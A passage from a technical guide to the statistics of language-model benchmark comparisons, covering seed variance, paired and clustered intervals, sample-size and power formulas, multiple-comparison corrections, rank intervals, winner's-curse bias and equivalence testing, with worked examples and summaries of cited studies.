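| 10 | 1.33 | +0.4 to +5.6 | +0.4 to +5.6 |

The intervals with 1.96 assume that the 1.2 points is known. In practice the analyst estimates it from the runs, and an estimate from a few runs can easily be much too small. Using the larger multiplier from Student's t distribution corrects for this. With K runs of each method, the estimate has 2(K − 1) degrees of freedom, so an interval based only on the spread between runs would use 2.31 instead of 1.96 for five runs of each method.

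Here the correction is smaller, because most of the variance comes from the questions, and 1,000 questions give a good estimate of that part. The Welch-Satterthwaite approximation combines the two. It divides the square of the total variance by the sum of each part's squared variance over its own degrees of freedom. For five runs, this gives

2.067² / ( 0.576²/8 + 1.491²/999 ) ≈ 98

degrees of freedom, and a multiplier of 1.98.

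A bootstrap can also combine the two sources of uncertainty. It should draw whole runs, separately for each method, and draw the questions once for all models, so that each question keeps the answers from every run. If a run of A and a run of B share a random split of the training data, the bootstrap should draw them as a pair. Three runs allow only ten different resamples, so the t interval is safer with so few runs.

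### Early comparisons of learning algorithms

By 1998, many researchers had compared two accuracies with the difference-of-proportions test, the z-test that Zhang and Niu later used. Dietterich found two faults in it. It treats the two accuracies as independent although both algorithms classify the same test examples, and it does not account for variation from the choice of training data or from randomness in training.

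Dietterich first simulated two algorithms, A and B, with the same overall error rate and opposite weaknesses. A made three times as many errors as B on one half of the population, and B made three times as many as A on the other half, so their errors were negatively correlated. At an overall error rate of 40%, the unpaired standard error is about 7% too small, which raises the false positive rate from 5% to roughly 7%. He then ran two real algorithms on three datasets, after weakening one of them until their accuracies matched. Here the test did not produce too many false positives, but it often missed real differences. He suspected that real algorithms fail on mostly the same examples, those near the boundary between two classes.

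McNemar's test corrects the first fault but not the second. Even so, its false positive rate didn't exceed 5% in any of these experiments. Dietterich recommended it for algorithms that researchers can train only once. For those they can train ten times, he proposed splitting the data in half five times, training on each half and testing on the other. This measures the variation from the training data directly and detects slightly more real differences than McNemar's test.

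McNemar's test probably performed well because it was tried on small test sets, where most of the error comes from the choice of examples. In our example, if the two methods were equally good, the paired interval from single runs would exclude zero in 7% of repetitions with 100 questions, 25% with 1,000 and 66% with 10,000. As with a single prompt, a larger test set makes a single-run comparison of methods more misleading.

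In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured each source of variation separately on five tasks, including image classification, two language tasks and a problem from immunology. For each source, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the starting values generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training data or repeating the search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

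Resampling the data, which was the largest source of variation, changed both the training set and the test set. On the three classification tasks, the resulting standard deviation was close to the binomial standard error for a test set of that size. So most of this variation came from the test set being finite, which the binomial formula already accounts for.

Researchers often tune the hyperparameters once and then repeat the training with new initial weights. Because these runs share hyperparameters, their errors are correlated, like those of questions about the same passage, and adding runs soon stops helping. Even in the best of the five tasks, any number of such runs was only about as informative as two complete repetitions, in which everything is redone, including the tuning. Also varying the data and the other random choices, still with a single tuning, took no more computing time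 and was as informative as 2 to 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task. One hundred of these single-tuning runs took 21 hours, whereas 100 complete repetitions took 1,070.

Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated decisions about which algorithm was better. Comparing single runs and requiring a gap as large as a typical published improvement gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of the improvements they considered meaningful. Averaging 50 runs but requiring the same gap reduced false positives to below 5% but missed about 90% of those improvements, because the threshold wasn't adjusted for the average's greater precision. They preferred to estimate the probability that a run of A beats a run of B, and to count A as better if the whole interval for this probability lies above 50% and its upper end is at least 75%. This test missed about 30%, with about 5% false positives.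 In our example, if the true gap between the methods is 3.0 points, a new pair of runs tested on 1,000 new questions would favor A 92% of the time.

### Seeds in language-model pretraining

For language models, Madaan and colleagues measured the effect of the starting values alone by training their ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same data in the same order. The table compares the standard deviation between seeds with the binomial standard error, calculated from the published 95% margins.

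| Benchmark | Items | Standard deviation between seeds | Binomial standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

Variation between seeds can't generally be treated as a minor addition to the binomial standard error. In the results of Madaan and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds is larger than the binomial standard error on 5 of the 14 benchmarks listed (counting two versions of MMLU separately), although on HellaSwag and HumanEval it is only about half as large. They concluded that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% interval, but they compared one standard deviation with a margin of 1.96 standard errors.

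### Luck with the test questions

A run can score above average because it produced a better model or because its model happened to get more of these particular questions right. Jordan (2023) argued in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* that the second reason accounts for nearly all the variation between runs in standard image classification. He trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

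Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. If some seeds produced better models, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the second half, and the top run did not beat the average. Rerunning the training and keeping the highest score would therefore have raised the reported accuracy but not the accuracy on new images.

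To separate luck from quality, Jordan counted how often the runs got each image wrong. Let eᵢ be that share for image i. If a run's errors on different images are independent, each image contributes a variance of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ), and the accuracy on n images has variance

( e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂) + … ) / n².

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance and multiplying by n/(n − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy. The square root of that estimate was only 0.033 points.

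The result does not hold for every kind of training. When Jordan stopped after 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points. He also fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but its true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its seeds did produce models of different quality.

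The true accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet photographs also varied much more on test images unlike their training data, with a standard deviation of 0.257 points on sketches compared with 0.034 on ordinary photographs. Benchmarks for language models often differ from the text on which the models trained, so it would be optimistic to assume a standard deviation as low as the one for CIFAR-10.

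The data from Madaan and colleagues support this caution. If seeds differed only by independent luck on each question, the standard deviation between their scores would be no larger than the binomial standard error, which also includes variation from the choice of questions. On MMLU, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.57 points and the binomial standard error was 0.37, so the remaining variation of at least 0.4 points must come from differences that affect many questions together. These models scored barely above guessing, and different seeds may have favored different answer letters. When the models chose between the texts of the answers instead of the letters, the standard deviation between seeds fell to 0.22 points.

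### Counting noise twice and leaving it out

The binomial standard error already includes the luck that Jordan measured, so adding the whole observed spread between runs counts this luck twice. To see this, let Q be the question variance, as before, and let W be the variance of the answers to a fixed question, now including changes caused by retraining. Let R be the variance of true accuracy between runs. If each run answers every question once, the scores on a fixed test vary between runs with variance

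S² = R + W/n.

The average score of K runs has a standard error of

√( Q/n + R/K + W/(nK) ) = √( Q/n + S²/K ).

An analyst can use the observed spread S, but should add S² only to the question variance, Q/n. The squared binomial standard error is about (Q + W)/n, and S² already includes W/n, so adding the two counts W/n twice. For a single CIFAR-10 run, the binomial standard error is 0.23 points. Combining it with the observed spread of 0.149 gives 0.27, but the correct value is still 0.23 because true accuracy hardly varies between runs.

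For a comparison of methods, the same formula works with paired differences. Q then refers to the difference between the methods on each question, and R and W are the sums over both methods. Suppose that half the paired variance in our example is question variance. With five runs of each method, the t intervals are:

| What the calculation includes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between runs only | 0.85 | +1.0 to +5.0 |
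| Spread between runs and question variance | 1.21 | +0.5 to +5.5 |
| Spread between runs and the full paired error of single runs | 1.49 | 0.0 to +6.0 |

The earlier interval for five runs, +0.1 to +5.9, was wider than necessary because its calculation didn't account for random variation in the answers averaging out over the runs.

The spread between runs is enough to calculate an error bar for the methods' expected accuracy on these 1,000 questions. For new questions, an error bar based only on seeds is too short, because every run is tested on the same questions. If a method's models all solved the same questions whatever the seed, the error bar would have zero length.

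A training curve, which plots a model's score at successive points in training, has the same limitation. Two curves may stay apart throughout training because one model happens to suit the questions. In Wang's comparison of two runs on SWE-bench Verified, one run was ahead throughout, but resampling the tasks without pairing often reversed the order. Curves can be a reasonable guide when the answers contribute much more variance than the questions, as they did for this closely related pair. Checking this requires a paired calculation, because the curves don't show the question variance.

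### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Many recent papers compare ways of training an existing language model further, either on example answers (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good results (reinforcement learning). The spread between seeds varies widely in these papers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) used five seeds on two collections of language tasks and found standard deviations from 0.3 points on one task to 4.3 on another. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), three seeds of reinforcement learning on programming problems differed by 0.5 points or less with a 32-billion-parameter model and by 0.7 to 1.0 with a 7-billion-parameter one. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents try to improve a small model, found a spread of mostly one to three points, but 6.9 on code for one agent.

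In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, saw no improvement in accuracy, and built five more training sets to fix the problem. They checked seed variation last, by training one configuration three times with different seeds. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had been trying to explain.

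Much of the variation came from logic questions whose possible answers were true, false and unknown. In one case, changing the seed lowered the share of true statements that a model recognized from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" more often. A shift like this changes many answers at once, so Jordan's description of errors as independent fits it poorly.

The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. If scores are normally distributed, three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation of anywhere from about 2 to 28. Taking 4.4 at face value, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated the number of runs per recipe needed for a 90% chance of detecting an effect:

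runs ≥ 2 × ( 3.24 × standard deviation / effect )².

Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have required about 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points would have required about 40, both more than they could do.

The spread can also differ between the two methods. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two sets of fine-tuning data as preparation for reinforcement learning, with three seeds each. One averaged 69.58% with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and the other 67.47% with a standard deviation of 1.08. If the true spreads are equal, the t interval for the 2.1-point difference is +0.4 to +3.9. Without that assumption, the error estimate depends mostly on the three more variable runs, and the interval widens to −0.5 to +4.7. The higher-scoring method led in every run, which is some evidence that it is better, but three seeds each are too few to be sure.

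The result is clearer in *SD-Search* (2026), which trains models to search for information, because there were five seeds and the spreads were similar. Its method averaged 42.8% and a rival 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The t interval for the gap is +1.2 to +3.6 points. The paper makes no formal claim of significance, because five seeds are few. The interval leaves out variance from the choice of questions, since all the runs answered the same ones.

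### Using checkpoints from one run

Developers usually save checkpoints, or copies of a model, during training, and testing several of them takes much less compute than training again. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, examined whether checkpoints can stand in for seeds. They trained 20 models with about a billion parameters each, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Scores moved noticeably even near the end of a run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, had a range of 1.7 points.

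Benchmarks with more variation between the last checkpoints also had more variation between runs. The variation between checkpoints accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in how much starting values affected scores, and 86% of the differences in how much data order affected them. A developer can therefore tell from a single run which benchmarks are noisy. But the two standard deviations need not be equal. All the checkpoints of a run share its starting values and most of its training, so a developer can't tell from their spread whether the whole run was lucky.

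Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints removes some of the noise. Heineman and colleagues tested this on a common decision, in which a developer trains small models on different datasets and uses their ranking to choose data for a large model. They scored models by the probability they gave to correct answers, averaged over 30 benchmarks. With only the final checkpoints, small and large models agreed on which dataset was better for 68.9% of pairs. Averaging checkpoints raised this modestly, to 71.3%, and required no further training.

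### When only one run is affordable

Large training runs are often too expensive to repeat. The simplest solution is to limit the claim to the two models and report the paired interval. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed for measurements that developers can repeat within one run, such as training speed, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy.

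If the claim has to be about the method, the analyst can calculate how much variation between runs it would survive. For A and B, the standard error has to stay below 3.0/1.96 = 1.53 points. After subtracting the paired variance, that leaves room for a standard deviation of

√( (1.53² − 1.22²)/2 ) = 0.65 points

in the true accuracy of each method. If A's developer has good reason to think that runs vary by less than this, the lead supports the new method. The CIFAR-10 and 32-billion-parameter results are below 0.65 points, and the Greek result is far above it. These figures come from other models and tasks, so they show only what is plausible.

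Repeating both methods at a smaller scale gives better evidence. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the smaller model varied more between seeds, so a small-scale estimate may be conservative, but two model sizes are not enough to establish a rule. Another option is to repeat only the method that takes less compute to train. If both methods have a spread of 1.2 points, five runs of the old method and one of the new reduce the standard error from 2.09 to 1.79 points and give an interval of −0.5 to +6.5. The single run of the new method then contributes most of the training variance. The new method's spread is also unknown, and *PRIOR* shows that assuming it equals the other method's spread can change the conclusion.

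## Choosing the number of questions, comparing many models and reporting the result

With 1,000 shared questions and a paired standard error of 1.22 points, the comparison of A and B can reliably detect only gaps of about 3.4 points or more. An evaluator can estimate this limit before running either model and use the same formula to decide how many questions to write. Calculations in this section treat questions as unrelated unless the calculation mentions passages.

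### How many questions a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test finds a significant gap when the true gap has a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and it varies around the true gap with a standard deviation of one standard error. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. The true gap, d, therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The standard error is √(V/n), where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one question. Solving for n gives

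n = (1.96 + 0.84)² V / d².

The best source for V is earlier results from similar models. Without them, an evaluator can use Wang's rule of thumb that V is about p(1 − p) for two models of accuracy p, or 0.16 when p is 80%. If the models answer different questions, V is twice that.

| Gap to detect | Questions needed, same for both models | Questions needed per model, different questions |
|---|---|---|
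| 5 points | 500 | 1,000 |
| 3 points | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 2 points | 3,100 | 6,300 |
| 1 point | 12,600 | 25,100 |

A 500-item benchmark can reliably detect a gap of about 5 points between two models near 80% accuracy, but models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard usually differ by much less.

For A and B, V is 0.149, so detecting a true gap of 3.0 points takes about 1,300 questions. With 1,000 questions, the power is 69%. If the questions come in groups of five per passage with a design effect of 1.8, the requirement rises to 2,340 questions on 468 passages. If half the variance comes from differences between a model's repeated answers to the same question, collecting five answers per question lowers the requirement for unrelated questions from 1,300 to about 780.

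Miller used this formula to recommend at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks. In his example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, but an arithmetic slip gave him a variance of 1/9 instead of 1/12, and the correct figure is 727. Both figures assume that each score is the model's probability of a right answer, with no randomness in the answers. If the same two models give one right-or-wrong answer per question, V rises from 1/12 to 5/12 and the test needs about 3,600 questions. So 1,000 questions is too few for many ordinary tests.

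Standard power calculators can also mislead users into choosing too few questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five formulas and programs on two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30. The correct number of shared questions is 1,028. Three of the five, including the popular G\*Power, give the number for each of two separate groups. A user who adjusts for pairing by multiplying that number by one minus the correlation gets 515, because the calculation counts only one model's variance.

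### What goes wrong in tests that are too small

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that many comparisons in language research were unlikely to detect the improvements they were designed to find. They estimated the smallest detectable gap for tests in GLUE, then a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, and compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record.

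| Test | Items | Smallest detectable gap | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Most of the papers did not report a significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated, from the accuracies and the likely overlap between models, that about half of the claimed improvements would have been significant.

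When power is low, the leads that reach significance also tend to be too large. If A were truly 1.0 point better than B, a test with a standard error of 1.22 points would find A significantly ahead only 13% of the time. A measured lead must be at least 2.4 points to be significant, and those that are would average 3.0 points, three times the true gap. A significant result from a small test is therefore weaker evidence about the size of a gap than its interval suggests, especially if researchers publish only significant results.

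Comparing rates of rare events takes even larger tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives unsafe answers to 1% of prompts and an improved version that halves this rate. The power to detect the improvement ranged from 15% to 59% across eight safety test suites. Reaching 80% power would take 4,670 prompts per model in an ordinary two-sided test, which matches the formula above for independent results. A suite too small for this comparison can still be large enough to show that one model's rate of unsafe answers is low, since that is easier than comparing two low rates.

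Kotawala also applied the formula to existing rankings, using each measured gap as d. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbors were too small for 80% power. The number rose to six when he treated the 14 subject categories as clusters. These gaps may still be statistically significant. Kotawala acknowledges that, with the measured gap as d, the 80% criterion amounts to requiring a z-score of 2.80 instead of 1.96. It therefore adds no information to the z-score. A's lead over B, with a z-score of 2.46, is significant but would fail the criterion. The formula is more useful for planning, when d is the smallest gap that would matter.

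### Why a ranking needs a correction

A 95% interval for one gap wrongly excludes zero in 5% of repetitions when the models are equally accurate. A leaderboard of ten models implies 45 such comparisons. If all ten are equally accurate, we expect 2.25 false positives, and the chance of at least one is about 63%, assuming that all pairs disagree equally often. (It would be 90% if the 45 tests were independent, but they share models.)

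In 1979 the statistician Sture Holm published a correction that limits the chance of one or more false positives to 5%, no matter how the tests depend on one another. With m comparisons, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on. The analyst then treats the first comparison whose product exceeds 0.05, and every comparison after it, as not significant.

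Suppose a third model, C, scores 77.5% on the same questions. The p-values are 0.0005 for A against C, 0.014 for A against B, and 0.21 for B against C. Holm's method multiplies these by 3, 2 and 1, giving 0.0015, 0.028 and 0.21, so A is significantly better than both B and C. On a leaderboard of ten models, A's lead over B would stay significant only if at least 42 of the 45 pairs had smaller p-values and were also significant.

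Holm's method corrects p-values but does not directly give intervals. Bonferroni's method gives the simplest corrected intervals by dividing the 5% equally among the comparisons. With three models, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.39, and the interval for A's lead over B is +0.1 to +5.9. With ten models, the multiplier is 3.26 and the interval is −1.0 to +7.0.

The correction depends on which comparisons the analyst makes, not on how many models are on the leaderboard. A company that decided in advance to choose between A and B can use the ordinary interval. Someone who searches the leaderboard for interesting gaps has in effect made all 45 comparisons, even if they report only a few.

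### Nine models on MMLU

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) introduces a free Python library for such comparisons and applies it to nine models' MMLU scores from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The scores range from 69.4% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 89.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The nine models form 36 pairs, and after Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant.

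The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are outdated, but readers can check the result using the published scores. The table shows ordinary unpaired tests with 14,042 questions per model.

| Pair | Gap (points) | z-score | p-value | Holm multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 2.38 | 0.017 | 3 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 2.24 | 0.025 | 2 | 0.051 |
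| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o | 0.8 | 2.19 | 0.029 | 1 | 0.029 |

Each of the three gaps is significant on its own, but none is significant after Holm's correction, because the first product is just above 0.05 and the procedure stops there. Chandrahas used random reshuffling instead of the normal approximation and got a corrected p-value of 0.065 for all three. The largest multiplier that matters here is 3, even though there are 36 comparisons, because the other 33 have smaller p-values. Testing only the eight neighboring pairs would have given the same multipliers and the same result.

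Chandrahas had to treat the models' results as independent because Meta published the totals but not each rival's answers. In the z-tests, a correlation of only 0.02 between the two models' item scores would make all three gaps significant after the correction. Wang's typical correlation of about 0.5 would raise the z-scores to between 3.1 and 3.4. Chandrahas says that three is therefore an upper limit on the number of insignificant gaps a paired analysis could find.

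That would be true if the other assumptions held, but Meta's MMLU score is an average that gives each subject equal weight, so its standard error could be up to 1.6 times the binomial one. If the claim covers new subjects as well as new questions, the subjects are also clusters, which could widen the intervals further.

The scores also come from different sources. Meta ran the rival models itself where it could, compared the results with the published numbers and kept whichever was higher. This tends to favor the rivals over Llama, and no interval based on the number of questions corrects for it. The scores also depend on the prompt, which here included five worked examples. Two of the three disputed gaps reversed when the models had no examples and could reason before answering, with GPT-4o leading Claude by 0.4 points and Llama 3 8B leading GPT-3.5 Turbo by 3.2. The case study demonstrates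 Holm's correction well, but we can't use it to judge whether the models in these pairs were equally good.

### Intervals for ranks

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes a way to use paired tests to estimate how far a model's leaderboard rank could be wrong. For each model, the analyst tests whether each other model is better and whether it is worse, and applies Holm's correction. The model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

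In Chandrahas's results, no model is significantly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and seven of the other eight are significantly worse, so its rank interval is 1 to 2. GPT-4o has the same interval. The largest Llama 3 model ranks exactly 3, because two models are significantly better and six are significantly worse.

If the correction covers only one model's tests, that model's interval contains its true rank with 95% probability. If it covers all models' tests together, the intervals are wider, but there is a 95% probability that they all contain their models' true ranks, so they remain valid for a reader who picks out a model after seeing the ranking.

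Neuhof and Benjamini tested 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 results per model as independent, every model's rank interval covered a single place. When they treated subjects as the units of analysis, some intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth.

A simpler method is to resample the questions many times and record the ranks each model gets. This fails for models that are almost equal, because the resamples come from a dataset where one of them already happens to be ahead. In simulations with tied models, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found that intervals built this way contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the method based on paired tests.

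### Picking the best of several results

Holm's correction limits false positives but doesn't adjust the estimated gaps, so reporting the best of several results still overstates the gap on average. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse.

Suppose A's developer has ten checkpoints, all as accurate as B, and reports the one that scores highest on the 1,000 questions. If, for every pair of these eleven models, one is right and the other wrong on about 150 questions, the chosen checkpoint will lead B by 1.3 points on average. Its ordinary paired interval will lie entirely above zero in 14% of repetitions, compared with 2.5% for a checkpoint chosen in advance.

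The same happens with prompts. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions and kept the one that scored best on a set of 8 to 256 questions, depending on the experiment. On other questions, part of the apparent gain disappeared, about as much as a statistical model of random noise predicted.

On public leaderboards, readers select a model by looking at the top entry. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates the resulting bias for SWE-bench Verified, using 173 entries from February 2026. The method repeatedly draws 268 tasks at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's 500 and finds the winner of each draw. It then averages how far the winners' scores exceed their scores on the full benchmark, and scales the result down because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500. The two systems tied for first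 scored 79.2%, with an estimated bias of 0.9 points, and the third-placed system scored 78.8%, with an estimated bias of 0.6. Subtracting these biases shrinks the leaders' advantage from 0.4 points to 0.1. In 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

To check the method, the researchers chose the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. The correction accounts only for luck with the tasks. If a developer tried twenty versions privately and submitted one, the correction can't adjust for the other nineteen because the leaderboard has no record of them.

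The safest remedy is to choose the prompt or checkpoint on one set of questions and compare it with B on another. The ordinary interval is then valid again, however many versions the developer tried. But with only 1,000 questions, splitting them in half increases the standard error of the final comparison from 1.22 to 1.73 points, so it is usually better to choose on a separate development set and save the benchmark for the final comparison.

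### Showing that two models are about equally good

Developers often claim that a cheaper version of a model is as accurate as the original because the difference is not significant. But on a test with very few questions, the difference between almost any two models would not be significant. A confidence interval that contains zero also contains other possible accuracy gaps, and the claim depends on how large those are.

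In an equivalence test, the analyst sets a margin before seeing the results: the largest accuracy gap that would not matter in practice. The models count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gap below that range and one to rule out a gap above it.

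Suppose a compressed version of A, which stores its parameters less precisely to save memory, misses 40 questions that A answered correctly and correctly answers 38 that A missed. It scores 81.8%. The gap is −0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.88, so the 90% interval is −1.7 to +1.3. We can conclude that the two versions are equivalent within 2 points, but not that they are equivalent within 1.

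Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a margin in advance, and none released the item-level results for the tasks in question. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Typically, the number of questions whose result changed was about five times the net difference in right answers. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of these the models were right on different questions. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't mean a user would see the same behavior.

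Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed to establish equivalence when the true difference is zero. For two models that disagree on 17.7% of questions and a margin of 2 points, it gives 2,730. Singh intends this to provide 80% power, but the formula uses 0.84 as in a test for a difference. An equivalence test has to rule out differences in both directions, so the power is only 60%. For 80%, the multiplier is 1.28, and

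n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (share of discordant items) / margin²,

which gives about 3,800 questions.

A gap can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, sets this margin at 10 points for the difference between the two languages. Four models showed a significant difference on a paired test, but it was at most 4.8 points. All 12 models above the lowest scores met the standard for equivalence. A 10-point margin is far too wide for comparing leading models, which are often ranked by gaps of one or two points.

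An analyst who did not set a margin can still report the smallest one the result would have met, which is 1.7 points for the compressed version of A. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds." They rule out larger differences but don't show that smaller ones are unimportant.

### Choosing the interval and reporting it

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and only 17% drew any of their questions by random sampling, which the population target assumes.

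The choice of interval depends first on whether the claim is about the benchmark's exact questions or new ones, and whether it is about two particular models or the methods that produced them. The calculation then depends on the available data. The table is for claims about new questions.

| Data available | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| Two totals, different questions | Unpaired; Newcombe or Agresti-Caffo if the test is short |
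| Two totals, same questions | Unpaired, with the narrowest and widest paired intervals the totals allow |
| Item-level results, unrelated questions | Paired; Bonett-Price if the test is short or the models rarely disagree |
| Item-level results, questions in clusters | Paired and clustered, with a t multiplier if there are fewer than about 50 clusters |
| Several answers per question | Average the answers to each question, then use the paired or clustered interval |
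| Results under several prompts or judges, or from several training runs | Add the variance between them if the claim extends beyond the ones tested |

If the claim covers only the questions in the benchmark, the analyst needs several answers from each model to each question, and the confidence interval uses only the variance among answers to the same question. For an average over several benchmarks, the analyst calculates the variance with the rule for weighted sums.

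If a report ranks several models or highlights gaps found by searching through many comparisons, the analyst should apply Holm's correction or give rank intervals. Arawjo's evalstats package automatically widens its intervals for multiple comparisons. If a developer chose a model or prompt for its high score, the analyst must make the comparison on questions that weren't used for that choice. To claim that two models are equally good, the analyst must show that the 90% interval for the gap lies within a margin stated in advance.

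The report should let a reader repeat the calculation or adapt it to another claim. Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions, since a reader can't infer it from the score. Releasing the item-level results is better still, because others can then compare the model with ones that did not yet exist. For A and B on the 200 passages, a complete results sentence would be:

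> Model A scored 3.0 percentage points higher than model B (82.0% against 79.0%; 95% confidence interval −0.2 to +6.2). The estimate and interval use paired differences on 1,000 questions in 200 passages, with one answer per question and standard errors clustered by passage. The interval applies to new passages of the same kind and does not include uncertainty from the choice of prompt, the grader, the computing setup or the training runs.
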